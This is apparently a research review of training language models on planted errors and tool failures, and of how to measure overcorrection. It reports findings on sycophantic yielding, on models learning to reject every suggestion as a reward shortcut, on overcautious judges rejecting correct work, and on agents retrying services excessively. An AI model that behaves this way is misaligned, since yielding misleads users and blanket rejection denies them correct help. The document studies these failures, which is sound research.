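One test is a maze in which the model sees only the exits from its current position. A small model solved 3.8% of the mazes after training on correct paths alone, and 76.5% after training with Pyligent. This comparison favors Pyligent, because correct paths contain no dead ends and so give the model no practice in leaving them. The comparison was fairer on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, where the solve rate was 65% with the alternative and 82% with Pyligent.

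In Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, success rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 13 points, but its results table shows 21.) The model trained with Pyligent solved nearly 700 problems that the other model didn't, and backtracking helped with just over 11% of these. Most of the gain seems to have come from choosing better steps in the first place, which may also explain much of the success of pretraining with errors.

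The researchers also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model once on all the examples the process had collected. This copy solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for the model that had practised on its own errors round by round. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that collected errors go out of date, although training in rounds may have other advantages.

Training the model on the failed paths three times instead of once made it better at choosing where to return to, but it usually solved fewer puzzles.

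### Planting failures in the tools

A planted wrong step may be a mistake that the model wouldn't make on its own. Planted tool failures largely avoid this problem, because a server can go down whichever model is using it, but they still have to look real. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that invented error messages differ from those of a real operating system. Its test environment therefore uses real files, databases and commands, and makes them fail at chosen points.

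*PALADIN* (2025) describes a supervised version of this training. The researchers inserted seven kinds of failure into records of tool use and had GPT-5 write the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues object that such collections go out of date as the model improves. This problem is serious for wrong tool calls, but less serious for failures that don't depend on the model.

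In reinforcement learning, the effect of failures depends on how often they occur. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model coped with occasional messages that a tool was unavailable. When 10% of calls failed, it learned more slowly and less steadily, because too few of its attempts succeeded and earned a reward.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) plant problems in at most half of the attempts. The problems include failed, incomplete and misleading tool results, and users who are vague or change their minds. Training starts without any planted problems, and their amount and difficulty increase whenever the success rate with them is within 5 points of the rate without them. The table shows average success on food delivery tasks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

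| Training | Test with planted problems | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Reinforcement learning without planted problems | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Planted problems, gradually increased | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Planted problems, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Planted problems in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |

The gradual method helped a lot on tests with planted problems and slightly on tests without them. A model that faced problems in every training attempt did worse than one that had never practised with them, even on the test full of problems. RECAP also did worse on ordinary prompts at the largest dose, though the drop was much smaller.

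In *Bench2Robust* (2026), Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon point out that random failures can reward the bad habit of always trying again, which looks robust if every failure disappears on the next try. They therefore trained a model on three kinds of task: some where trying again could work, some where the agent had to use a different tool, and some where nothing worked and the agent was supposed to stop and ask for help.

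With working tools, training barely changed their 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on new customer service tasks (64.3% before, 64.5% after). With failing tools, training raised it from 20.1% to 26.4%. During training, the model was given notes about which failures usually pass and which tools can replace each other, because without them it seldom recovered and had few successes to learn from. Giving the untrained model these notes during the test, and updating them after each task, raised success with failing tools to 36.9%, more than training did. Combining training with the notes raised it to 40.8%.

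The training gave no reward for correctly stopping when a task was impossible, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned when to give up. The researchers warn that training agents to persist could lead them to bombard real services with repeated requests. To discourage this, they give no reward to an agent that makes the same call four or more times.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine planted failures with real mistakes. They logged 177,700 tool results from existing tests, found 24,510 errors and sorted these into eight kinds. In training, they plant all eight kinds about equally often, so the model gets enough practice with the rare ones.

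Nine models then attempt tasks with these failures. When one goes wrong, the trainers have the model they are training take over at the first wrong turn, with a hint drawn from successful attempts. They keep the continuations that complete the task, delete the hint and fine-tune the model on them. The model then practises on its own attempts with reinforcement learning, mostly without planted failures.

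The trained model scored 29.1% on a test with unreliable tools and users, compared with 12.3% before training and 25.9% for Chen, Cai and colleagues' method. But the older method did better on one of the test's two halves, and its scores appear to come from the earlier paper rather than a new run under the same conditions. Of the parts Dong and colleagues tried removing, the exercises that start from a wrong turn made the most difference to the score. They did not try removing the planted failures, so it is unclear how much these contributed.

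### What each kind of error costs

Training on a model's own errors requires finding them. DAgger needs an expert who can judge every step, Pyligent needs exact rules, and Zhang and colleagues' method needs the correct call. Such checks are available for Sudoku, for example, but not for most business advice. Planting errors only partly removes the need for checks, because reinforcement learning on planted errors still requires a way to check the final answer.

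A model's own errors also become rarer as it improves. A trainer who wants 1,000 errors needs about 2,000 attempts from a model that is right half the time, but about 100,000 from one that is right 99% of the time. Harder problems produce more errors, but the model may be unable to fix many of those errors.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, give an idea of how many errors a model can fix. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed solutions to competition problems and let the model continue each one several times from the last correct step. In just over 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer. The other failures may have needed more attempts, or knowledge that the model lacked.

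The same study found that more than 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the solution. Wu and colleagues planted their errors at random places, so most would fall after that point, where this model's own errors seldom begin. A trainer could therefore study a model's own errors before deciding where to plant artificial ones.

Planting has its clearest advantage when an error is rare or dangerous. An agent might pay a bill twice in only one of every 100,000 tasks, and letting it practise with real money would be risky. In a simulation, the trainer can stage the double payment as often as needed and check whether the agent notices it and asks for a refund.

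For ordinary reasoning errors, the evidence favours training on a model's own current mistakes, but direct comparisons are scarce. Kumar and colleagues varied the training method as well as the errors. *DenoiseRL* kept the method the same and found that a weaker model's errors helped more than the model's own, but the model's own errors were produced before training and may have been out of date.

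## Whether models learn to distrust correct information

If every answer a trainer plants is wrong, a model can earn its reward by rejecting them all without checking. How much reward it earns this way depends on the question and on how often the planted answers are correct.

### When every suggestion is wrong

A model that doesn't know which of four options is right scores 25% on average by guessing. If the user suggests an option, and in training the suggestion is always wrong, a model that follows it scores 0%. A model that ignores it still scores 25%, and a model that avoids it guesses among the other three options and scores 33%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards avoiding the suggested option, although the model has learned nothing about the subject. If a real user later suggests the right option, the model rules it out and scores 0%.

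The shortcut helps more on questions with fewer possible answers. If the suggested answer is always wrong, a model that avoids it scores 100% on true/false questions. With ten options, avoiding it raises a guesser's score only from 10% to 11%, and on open-ended problems it barely helps.

Avoiding suggestions also helps a model less if it knows more. A model that knows the answer to 80% of four-option questions and guesses the rest scores 85% if it ignores wrong suggestions and just under 87% if it avoids them when guessing. If the suggestions are correct, it scores 80% by avoiding them when guessing, but would score 100% by following them.

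The models that Nam and colleagues trained could have learned this shortcut, since every planted answer was wrong.

### What correct suggestions change

Suppose a share c of the suggestions is correct, and the rest are picked at random from the three wrong options. A guessing model then scores c if it follows every suggestion, 1/4 if it ignores them and (1 − c)/3 if it always picks one of the other options.

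| Suggestions that are correct | Follow | Ignore | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | 3% |

A model that is guessing should avoid the user's suggestion only if fewer than one suggestion in four is correct. If exactly one in four is correct, following the suggestion is no better than guessing at random, so the model can score higher only by knowing the subject. If more than one in four is correct, a guessing model should follow the suggestion. A trainer who makes half of the suggestions correct therefore removes the reward for blanket distrust, but also rewards the model for trusting the user when it doesn't know the answer.

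A model that knows something should combine its knowledge with the suggestion. By Bayes' rule, a suggestion multiplies the odds of the suggested option by 3c/(1 − c), where c is the share of suggestions that are correct. If half are correct, the odds triple. Say the model gives option A a 70% chance and the other three 10% each, and the user suggests B. B rises to 25% and A falls to 58%, so the model should stay with A. If the model instead starts with 40% for A and 20% for each of the others, B rises to 43% and A falls to 29%, so it should switch.

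The right amount of trust depends on c, and a trainer seldom knows how often real suggestions will be correct. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with one fixed share of inappropriate material in their context did significantly worse when that share changed. It also describes training on equal numbers of examples from several mixtures, but notes that real contexts can contain any proportion of such material. People who searched simulated baggage for weapons similarly adjusted to the mixture.

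### Tests with correct beginnings

Kim and colleagues, whose training used only the beginnings of a model's own failed solutions, ran the most direct test. They compared the trained model with other versions of the same model on 131 mathematics problems, giving each either the problem alone or the problem with the first 30% of a wrong or right solution.

| Training | Nothing supplied | Wrong beginning | Right beginning |
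|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, same problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The model trained on failed beginnings gained less from a right beginning than the untrained one did, and it ended up lower, at 65.5% compared with 70.3%. It had a little less room to gain because it started slightly higher, but that can't fully explain the smaller gain, since a higher start wouldn't make it end up lower.

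The fairest comparison is with the model trained on harder problems, which did equally well without a supplied beginning. The model trained on failed beginnings scored almost 11 points higher than that model after a wrong beginning and almost 7 points lower after a right one. The gap between scores after right and wrong beginnings was therefore 19 points instead of 36. A model that relied less on any beginning would show this pattern even if it had not become better at telling good reasoning from bad.

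On these figures, the training helps overall only if more than about 39% of the beginnings the model receives are wrong. Kim and colleagues call the trade-off mild and point out that the model also improved on ordinary problems, where nobody supplies a beginning. They tested one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only in mathematics.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar drawback with preference training. Training only on misleading context made models more accurate when the context was misleading, but less accurate when it was correct or when there was none. Supervised fine-tuning and warnings in the prompt had similar side effects. The paper proposes giving equal weight to training pairs with misleading, correct, irrelevant and no added context. It also points out that a model that ignores all context will look robust if a test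 compares only clean prompts with misleading ones.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions whose first step contained one planted error. On 100 ordinary problems, it scored 41%, the same as a model trained without planted errors. When given a flawed first step, it scored 24% and the other model scored 19%, but with 100 problems that difference could easily be chance.

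Amjith and colleagues considered whether such training would teach the model to expect errors where there were none. They took the equal scores on ordinary problems as evidence that it had not. But an ordinary problem includes no earlier reasoning for the model to distrust. To test for excessive distrust, they would have had to give the model a correct first step.

### Stubbornness after training to resist persuasion

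More evidence comes from related research on training models not to give in when someone argues with them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, October 2024) showed that one-sided training can go badly wrong.

Two small models debated trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies, some after being told to be accepting and some after being told to resist. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the turns that followed from it. The researchers then paired replies with different scores and used them for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. One version used only pairs in which resisting was better, another only pairs in which accepting was better, and a third a balance of both.

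In one test, an opponent argued for a false claim over several rounds. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the claim 61% of the time before training, 15% after training to resist and 23% after balanced training. The next test also included wrong answers that the other speaker corrected. Each cell in the table gives results before training, after training to resist and after balanced training.

| Model | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
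|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25%, 65%, 53% | 66%, 22%, 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27%, 55%, 62% | 59%, 19%, 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55%, 51%, 80% | 62%, 14%, 69% |

After being trained to resist, all three models rejected most accurate corrections. The largest model didn't even get better at keeping correct answers, probably because it stopped answering questions in some training runs. The two smaller models became much better at keeping correct answers, but their acceptance of accurate corrections fell by even more.

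With balanced training, both Llama models matched or beat their original scores in both columns. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The model had learned to compare how plausible the answers were, much as one would with Bayes' rule in the example above. This works only if the model finds the right answer more plausible than the wrong one.

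The test favoured balanced training by using the same mix of examples, half calling for resistance and half for acceptance. It therefore does not show how the models would behave if nine out of ten corrections were right.

### Giving in to pressure and learning from evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how models respond to disagreement with and without evidence. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" The researchers call changing the answer in response *unsupported yielding*. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a short note with evidence for the right one. They call correcting the answer in response *rational updating*.

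The researchers used DPO to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep correct answers under pressure. The worst result came from Llama 3.1 8B on a set of true/false claims. It gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers 53.7 points less often after reading a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same note as an opinion. Before this training, the model had made these corrections 80% and 56% of the time, respectively, on another part of the same dataset, so the training seems to have removed most of its ability to learn from evidence the user presented.

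On questions about little-known people and places, the same model's rate of giving in fell by 41.9 points and its correction rate rose by about 10 points. So the trade-off is not inevitable, but it is common. Across four models and four datasets, the training made models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations, and in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. Some of these losses were tiny, including one of 1.2 points.

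Ma and colleagues then trained the models on both skills together. In 7 of the 16 combinations, one measure still improved while another got worse. But joint training fixed the worst case. On the true/false claims, Llama 3.1 8B now gave in 26.4 points less often and corrected slightly more of its wrong answers than before training. Joint training did not help Qwen3 8B, which had rarely given in before and now did so more often on three of the four datasets. Supervised fine-tuning led to similar numbers of trade-offs.

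To find out why the two behaviours are hard to separate, the researchers estimated how much each part of a model contributed to the change in its answer, first under pressure and then after evidence. For each behaviour they listed the 50 most important *neurons*, the small units that make up much of the network, and the 50 most important *attention heads*, which carry information from one part of a text to another. On one dataset, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of the listed neurons and 26 to 35 of the attention heads, depending on the model. Two random lists of neurons would share almost none.

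They also measured how each kind of message shifted the model's internal activity. The shifts were in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If training weakens a part of the model that both behaviours use, it will tend to weaken both.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared each message with no second message, so some of the shared parts may respond to any second message, even an irrelevant one, and have little to do with changing an answer. When they adjusted the models' internal activity directly, removing the overlap between the two directions raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to only 10 out of 36.

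### Using good reasoning as well as escaping bad reasoning

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open models on both skills. To measure recovery, they interrupted a model's correct reasoning on a problem it could solve, inserted a passage the model had written about a different problem, and let it continue. To measure the use of good reasoning, they took problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the beginning of a stronger model's solution.

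Being good at mathematics did not make a model good at recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on ordinary mathematics problems, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Recovery was also nearly unrelated to skill at using help. Among the ten models that took both tests in mathematics, LIMO-32B was the worst at recovery but one of the best at using help.

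None of the models made good use of the partial solutions they were given. On a shared set of hard mathematics problems, the best model solved only 9.2% after reading the beginning of a good solution. Across each model's own set of hard problems, about 19% of the supplied beginnings already contained the right answer, yet models often rejected it and gave a wrong one. These results can be explained without training on planted errors. A model may distrust a good beginning or be unable to follow it, and the second is quite likely on problems this hard.

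Li and Goyal also trained two small models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the models made their own mistakes. Recovery rose by 15 to 29 points, and the use of good reasoning rose by 8 to 9 points. So training can improve recovery without making a model worse at using help. Kim and colleagues found a drawback when every supplied beginning came from a failed attempt, but they used different problems and models, so the two results don't directly compare the methods.

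### Right answers that models abandon

A model can also become prone to rejecting its own correct work. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for this in two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. They controlled how long each model reasoned by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop early, and recorded its answer at each length.

In one competition problem, a model had correctly counted 220 arrangements after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had changed its answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some of them twice. The researchers read 80 randomly chosen cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, the reasoning had deteriorated.

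It is unclear how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues conclude that once a model has written about 7,000 tokens, right answers turn wrong more often than the reverse, but accuracy was still rising between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. From 12,000 tokens onwards, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and only 24 from wrong to right. On a set of 60 problems, that would be a net loss of 55 right answers, yet the accuracy they report fell by less than one percentage point.

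Their results on 198 postgraduate science questions are a little more convincing. One model's accuracy peaked at 55.6% after 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% by 16,000, a loss of about five questions. The added "Wait" may have contributed to this drop, because it suggests to the model that something is wrong. The researchers found a similar decline in solutions that had become long without an added "Wait", but models tend to write more when a problem is hard.

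### How far these results apply to planted errors

Most of this evidence comes from training models to resist pressure, which rewards a model for keeping its answer. Training on planted errors often rewards the opposite, because when the error is the assistant's own earlier answer, the model has to abandon it. If the earlier answer is always wrong in training, the model seems more likely to learn to drop right answers than to refuse corrections. When the planted error is a user's wrong suggestion, the training is much more like training to resist pressure, and the stubbornness that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found is a more relevant warning.

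Other evidence suggests that trainers can avoid the trade-off. RECAP, which planted flawed reasoning in both harmful and harmless requests, made one model both safer and more helpful than ordinary training did. Balanced training likewise improved both resistance to persuasion and acceptance of it. But GPT-OSS-20B became worse at using correct drafts even though its fine-tuning examples contained as many correct drafts as wrong ones.

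Current models also start out too trusting. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models suggested answers to questions and attributed these to various sources, including a dog. The dog's suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, enough to raise a probability of 25% to about 71%. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average increase was still 0.44, enough to raise 25% to about 34%. The models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of its source and sometimes treated it as an instruction. Models like these need to be considerably more suspicious of bad sources, but training that lowers their trust in every source equally would also make them less likely to use help from good ones.

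## How to measure overcorrection

To show whether training has improved a model's judgement or only made it more likely to reject suggestions, a test needs to include wrong suggestions, correct suggestions and questions with no suggestion.

### One question in three contexts

One way to measure overcorrection is to ask the model 1,000 questions that have known answers and were not in its training data. Each question appears in three separate conversations: one with nothing added, one with a correct suggestion ("I think the answer is B") and one with a wrong suggestion. The wording and position of the suggestion stay the same throughout. The test compares the model before and after training on planted errors and, if possible, a copy that had the same training without planted errors. Without that copy, an effect of further training in general could look like an effect of the planted errors.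 With all three models, the test takes 9,000 answers.

The next step is to split the questions by whether the model answered correctly without a suggestion. Wrong suggestions do harm mainly on the questions it got right, and correct suggestions help on the ones it got wrong. Training can change which questions a model gets right without a suggestion, so it is best to compare two models on the questions both got right and, separately, on those both got wrong.

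The table shows invented results for a model that, without suggestions, gets the same 750 questions right before and after training. For simplicity, suggestions change only the answers in the table.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost after a wrong suggestion | 375 of 750 (50%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| Wrong answers corrected after a correct suggestion | 200 of 250 (80%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
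| Accuracy with nothing suggested | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy with wrong suggestions | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy with correct suggestions | 95% | 90% |

A test that used only wrong suggestions would find the gain of 30 points but miss the loss of 5. The loss is fairly mild, because the trained model still does better with a correct suggestion than without one. A model that ignored suggestions would score 75% in every context. A model that automatically rejected suggestions would score below 75% when they were correct, because it would abandon answers it could have found alone. The clearest sign of overcorrection is therefore a rise in the number of questions that the model gets right alone but wrong after a correct suggestion.

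Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran a similar test on four methods that train a model to give the same answer with and without a suggestion. They count training as *selective* if the model follows harmful suggestions at least 5 percentage points less often and its use of helpful ones falls by at most half as much. The invented model just passes, with drops of 40 and 20 points. None of the four methods passed on either of the two small models trained. In seven of the eight combinations of method and model, the use of helpful suggestions fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the following of harmful ones. In the eighth, training barely reduced how often the model followed harmful suggestions.

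They also used only questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, and suggested either the correct option or a wrong option other than the model's own answer. The model therefore had to give up its answer to follow either suggestion. Before training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less often, and the two drops differed by no more than 7 points. These models had learned to give suggestions less weight, correct or not.

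The number of questions in each group limits how small a change the test can detect. If a model corrects 60% of 250 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 50 wrong answers, it is about 14 points.

### Counting changes in both directions

Two rates describe what happens to a model's answers after a suggestion, an objection or a second look:

right-to-wrong rate = right answers that became wrong / all answers that were right at first

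wrong-to-right rate = wrong answers that became right / all answers that were wrong at first

A review changes accuracy only by the number of answers it corrects minus the number it spoils, so accuracy can rise while the model spoils more right answers. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and then reviews its answers. Before training, the review corrects 30 answers and spoils 10, so accuracy ends at 72%. After training, it corrects 120 and spoils 60, so accuracy ends at 76%. Final accuracy is 4 points higher, but the right-to-wrong rate has risen from 1.4% to 8.6%.

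*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a rise in accuracy hid the loss of correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, then criticized and revised its answers. It lost more than three-quarters of the answers it first got right, but its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it corrected a larger number of wrong ones.

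The overcorrection rate depends on whether spoiled answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model first got right. Haiku spoiled 77% of its right answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled 27%. Stav and colleagues give shares of all questions, which makes Haiku look slightly more careful (8.5% against 9.3%) because Gemini had far more right answers to lose.

Some of Haiku's losses were probably due to chance. A model that gets 11% of multiple-choice questions right is often guessing, and a second guess is usually wrong. To account for this, evaluators can ask the model to answer again without giving it any reason to change. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) did this with eleven commercial models, replaying each conversation with the user's objection deleted and everything else identical, including the request for a new answer. The effect of the objection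 is the rate of changed answers with it minus the rate without it. On some arithmetic problems, Haiku changed its answer about 26% of the time with no objection, so attributing every change to the objection would have overstated its effect.

### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

Signal detection theory turns the results into one number for discrimination and another for the suspicion threshold. Let H be the share of wrong contexts that the model rejects and F the share of correct contexts that it rejects. If the context is a suggested answer, the model rejects it by giving a different final answer. Then

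d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A model that can't tell wrong contexts from correct ones has a d' of 0, and a higher d' means the model distinguishes them better. If c is 0, the model accepts wrong contexts as often as it rejects correct ones. A negative c means it rejects too readily by that standard, and a positive c means it accepts too readily.

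Suppose a model rejects 90% of wrong contexts and 10% of correct ones before training, and 98% and 30% afterwards.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 0 |
| After training | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.05 + 0.52 = 2.58 | −0.76 |

The model has become much more likely to treat any context as wrong, but hardly any better at telling wrong contexts from correct ones. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 98% when all the contexts are wrong, but falls from 90% to 84% when half are correct. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can confirm where a photograph was taken, avoids plain accuracy because the score would depend on how many false locations the researchers had included.

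*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used these measures on models that check other models' work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Half the recommendations contained a planted error, such as a restaurant above the customer's budget. Some came with a detailed account of how carefully another model had supposedly checked them. The account raised the share of correct recommendations that the judges rejected from 39% to 60%, and lowered their accuracy from 80% to 70%. Their d' did not fall (2.42 without the account, 2.66 with it), but c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. A company that looked only at accuracy might replace these models with more capable ones, even though the problem was their threshold.

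The rise in d' deserves less trust than the shift in c. With the detailed account, the judges rejected every wrong recommendation, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of how well people check AI output, is to calculate

H = (wrong contexts rejected + 0.5) / (wrong contexts + 1)

and to treat F the same way. With about 285 judgements of wrong recommendations, a perfect record becomes 99.8%, which gives a d' of about 2.7. With only 20, it would become 97.6%, and d' would be about 1.7. When a model catches every error, d' therefore depends heavily on the size of the test. The planted errors should be hard enough that the model misses some of them.

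Two other things can distort d'. A model that knows an answer can reject a wrong suggestion without examining it, so d' also rises when training teaches the model more about the subject. The tester can check for this by measuring the model's accuracy when nothing is suggested. The formulas also assume that the evidence of error varies as much among wrong contexts as among correct ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need this assumption. The tester asks for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, and calculates the same kind of discrimination score that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used for the fake-news games, where 0.5 means guessing.

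This works only if the ratings help distinguish correct judgments from wrong ones. Qwen3-Next, one of the judges in the restaurant experiment, averaged 94.4% confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9% when it correctly accepted one.

### How often the context is wrong

The share of rejections that are justified depends on how common errors are, as well as on H and F. Suppose a model rejects 90% of wrong contexts and 10% of correct ones. Given 10,000 contexts, of which 2% are wrong, it rejects 180 of the 200 wrong ones and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones, so only about 16% of its 1,160 rejections are justified. If half the contexts were wrong, 90% of its rejections would be justified.

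When errors are rare, a model should therefore need stronger evidence before it rejects something. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. If only mistakes carry a cost, it becomes

β = (share correct / share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a correct context / cost of accepting a wrong one)

The model should reject a context only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong context as from a correct one. If 2% of contexts are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 98/2, or 49. The best value of c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d', which is 3.89/2.56, or about 1.5. At that threshold, the same model would catch only 41% of the wrong contexts, but it would reject only 25 of the 9,800 correct ones. Its total mistakes would fall from 1,000 to about 144.

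If accepting a wrong context is 49 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, β is 1 and the original threshold of c = 0 is best. So the same behaviour can be overcautious for a homework helper and sensible for a program that checks prescriptions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues make a similar calculation for their judges and find that, with equal numbers of correct and wrong recommendations, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

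The same reasoning shows when training is worth its side effects. If it adds G points of accuracy on wrong contexts and costs L points on correct ones, it helps overall only when the share of wrong contexts is above

L / (G + L)

The invented model in the first table gained 30 points and lost 5, so the break-even share is 5/35, or about 14%. Average accuracy falls by 1.5 points if 10% of suggestions are wrong and rises by 2 points if 20% are wrong.

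Most prompts may contain no suggestion, and a small loss of accuracy on those can outweigh the gain on the rest. Suppose one prompt in ten contains a suggestion and a third of the suggestions are wrong. The training then adds about 0.7 points to average accuracy. If it also lowers accuracy by one point on the 90% of prompts without suggestions, that subtracts 0.9 points from the average, and the model ends up worse.

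### Controls that keep the test fair

**Equally plausible contexts.** Correct and wrong suggestions should have the same length, tone and amount of reasoning, and the wrong answers should be ones that people or models commonly give. If only the correct suggestions come with good arguments, even a model with poor judgement will look discerning. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested suggestions with and without reasons on questions a model was unsure about, keeping the model's own earlier answer in the conversation. Correct suggestions fixed 23.3% of wrong answers when they only stated the answer, and 71.4% when they gave a reason. Wrong suggestions made 1.9% of right answers wrong without a reason, and 20.5% with one. Comparing correct suggestions that give reasons with wrong ones that don't would therefore make the model look almost impossible to mislead.

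**Unseen kinds of error.** Even the position of a suggestion can affect how well a method works. Gupta and colleagues put every training suggestion before the question. When they moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced harmful following by less than a tenth. A test should vary the position and wording of the suggestion and the kind of error, for example by replacing a wrong final answer with a wrong step or a false statement in a document.

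**The model's own errors.** One way to measure overcorrection is to have the model attempt each question about 20 times, then put some of its right and wrong attempts back into the conversation as earlier answers. The wrong attempts should be answers the model gives often. When Huang and Zhang put back an answer that a model gave only in a minority of attempts, a fairly confident opposing opinion made nine of ten models 33 to 77 points more likely to drop it. The models dropped such answers almost regardless of what the user said, so they were probably returning to their usual answer rather than noticing a mistake.

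The repeated attempts also show how sure the model is. On moral questions where the models' attempts were divided, the same kind of opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than where they all agreed. Results for the two groups should be reported separately, or a test with many easy questions will hide how the model behaves on hard ones.

**Corrections that leave the answer unchanged.** Wu and colleagues did not penalize a false announcement of a mistake if the next line was right, and comparing final answers also misses these false announcements. In an example from *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly answered that an angle x in a triangle was 28°. Its argument was flawed, but its critique missed the flaw and instead objected that the solution neglected a right angle, which the problem doesn't mention. The equation it proposed would make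 x equal to −34°. The model then rewrote the solution and again answered 28°, so a count of changed answers would not include this case. Evaluators can catch false corrections by giving the model fully correct solutions and counting every false claim of an error and every needlessly rewritten step.

Training on planted errors can make models write more, as it did in *DenoiseRL*, so both models should have the same length limit, and the test should report how much each one writes. Suggestions also lengthen the prompt, so it helps to add a fourth context with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Chen, Zheng and colleagues checked for an effect of length differently, by labelling each review with the restaurant it described. When the recommendations came with the longest account, the labels reduced false rejections by 21 to 32 points in three of the models, so length alone could not explain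 those rejections.

If each test question is in a new conversation, the model can't tell how many of the test's suggestions are wrong. The error rate can still affect it through training, or within a conversation that contains many suggestions. Researchers can test the effect of training by training copies of the model with, say, 10%, 50% and 90% wrong suggestions and giving them all the same test. They can test the effect within a conversation by putting 20 questions in one conversation and varying how many of the suggestions are wrong. As errors become more common, a model with good judgement should become more suspicious, but its d' should stay about the same.

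**The form of the answer.** One of Gupta and colleagues' trained models chose option D for 54% of questions when the prompt didn't suggest an answer. A model like this seems to resist suggestions of A, B or C because it favours D, so the order of the options needs to vary. Huang and Zhang found that objections push models towards the word "no", whatever the question. Asking both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable cancels much of this bias. Letting the model write out its answer is also safer than inferring the answer from its most likely first word or letter. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, these two methods gave different results on up to a fifth of prompts.

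### What recent studies count

Researchers who study sycophancy often count changed answers in one direction only. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model gives up a right answer when the user objects, but not how often it corrects a wrong one, since a correction is not clearly an error. This makes sense as a measure of sycophancy, but a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

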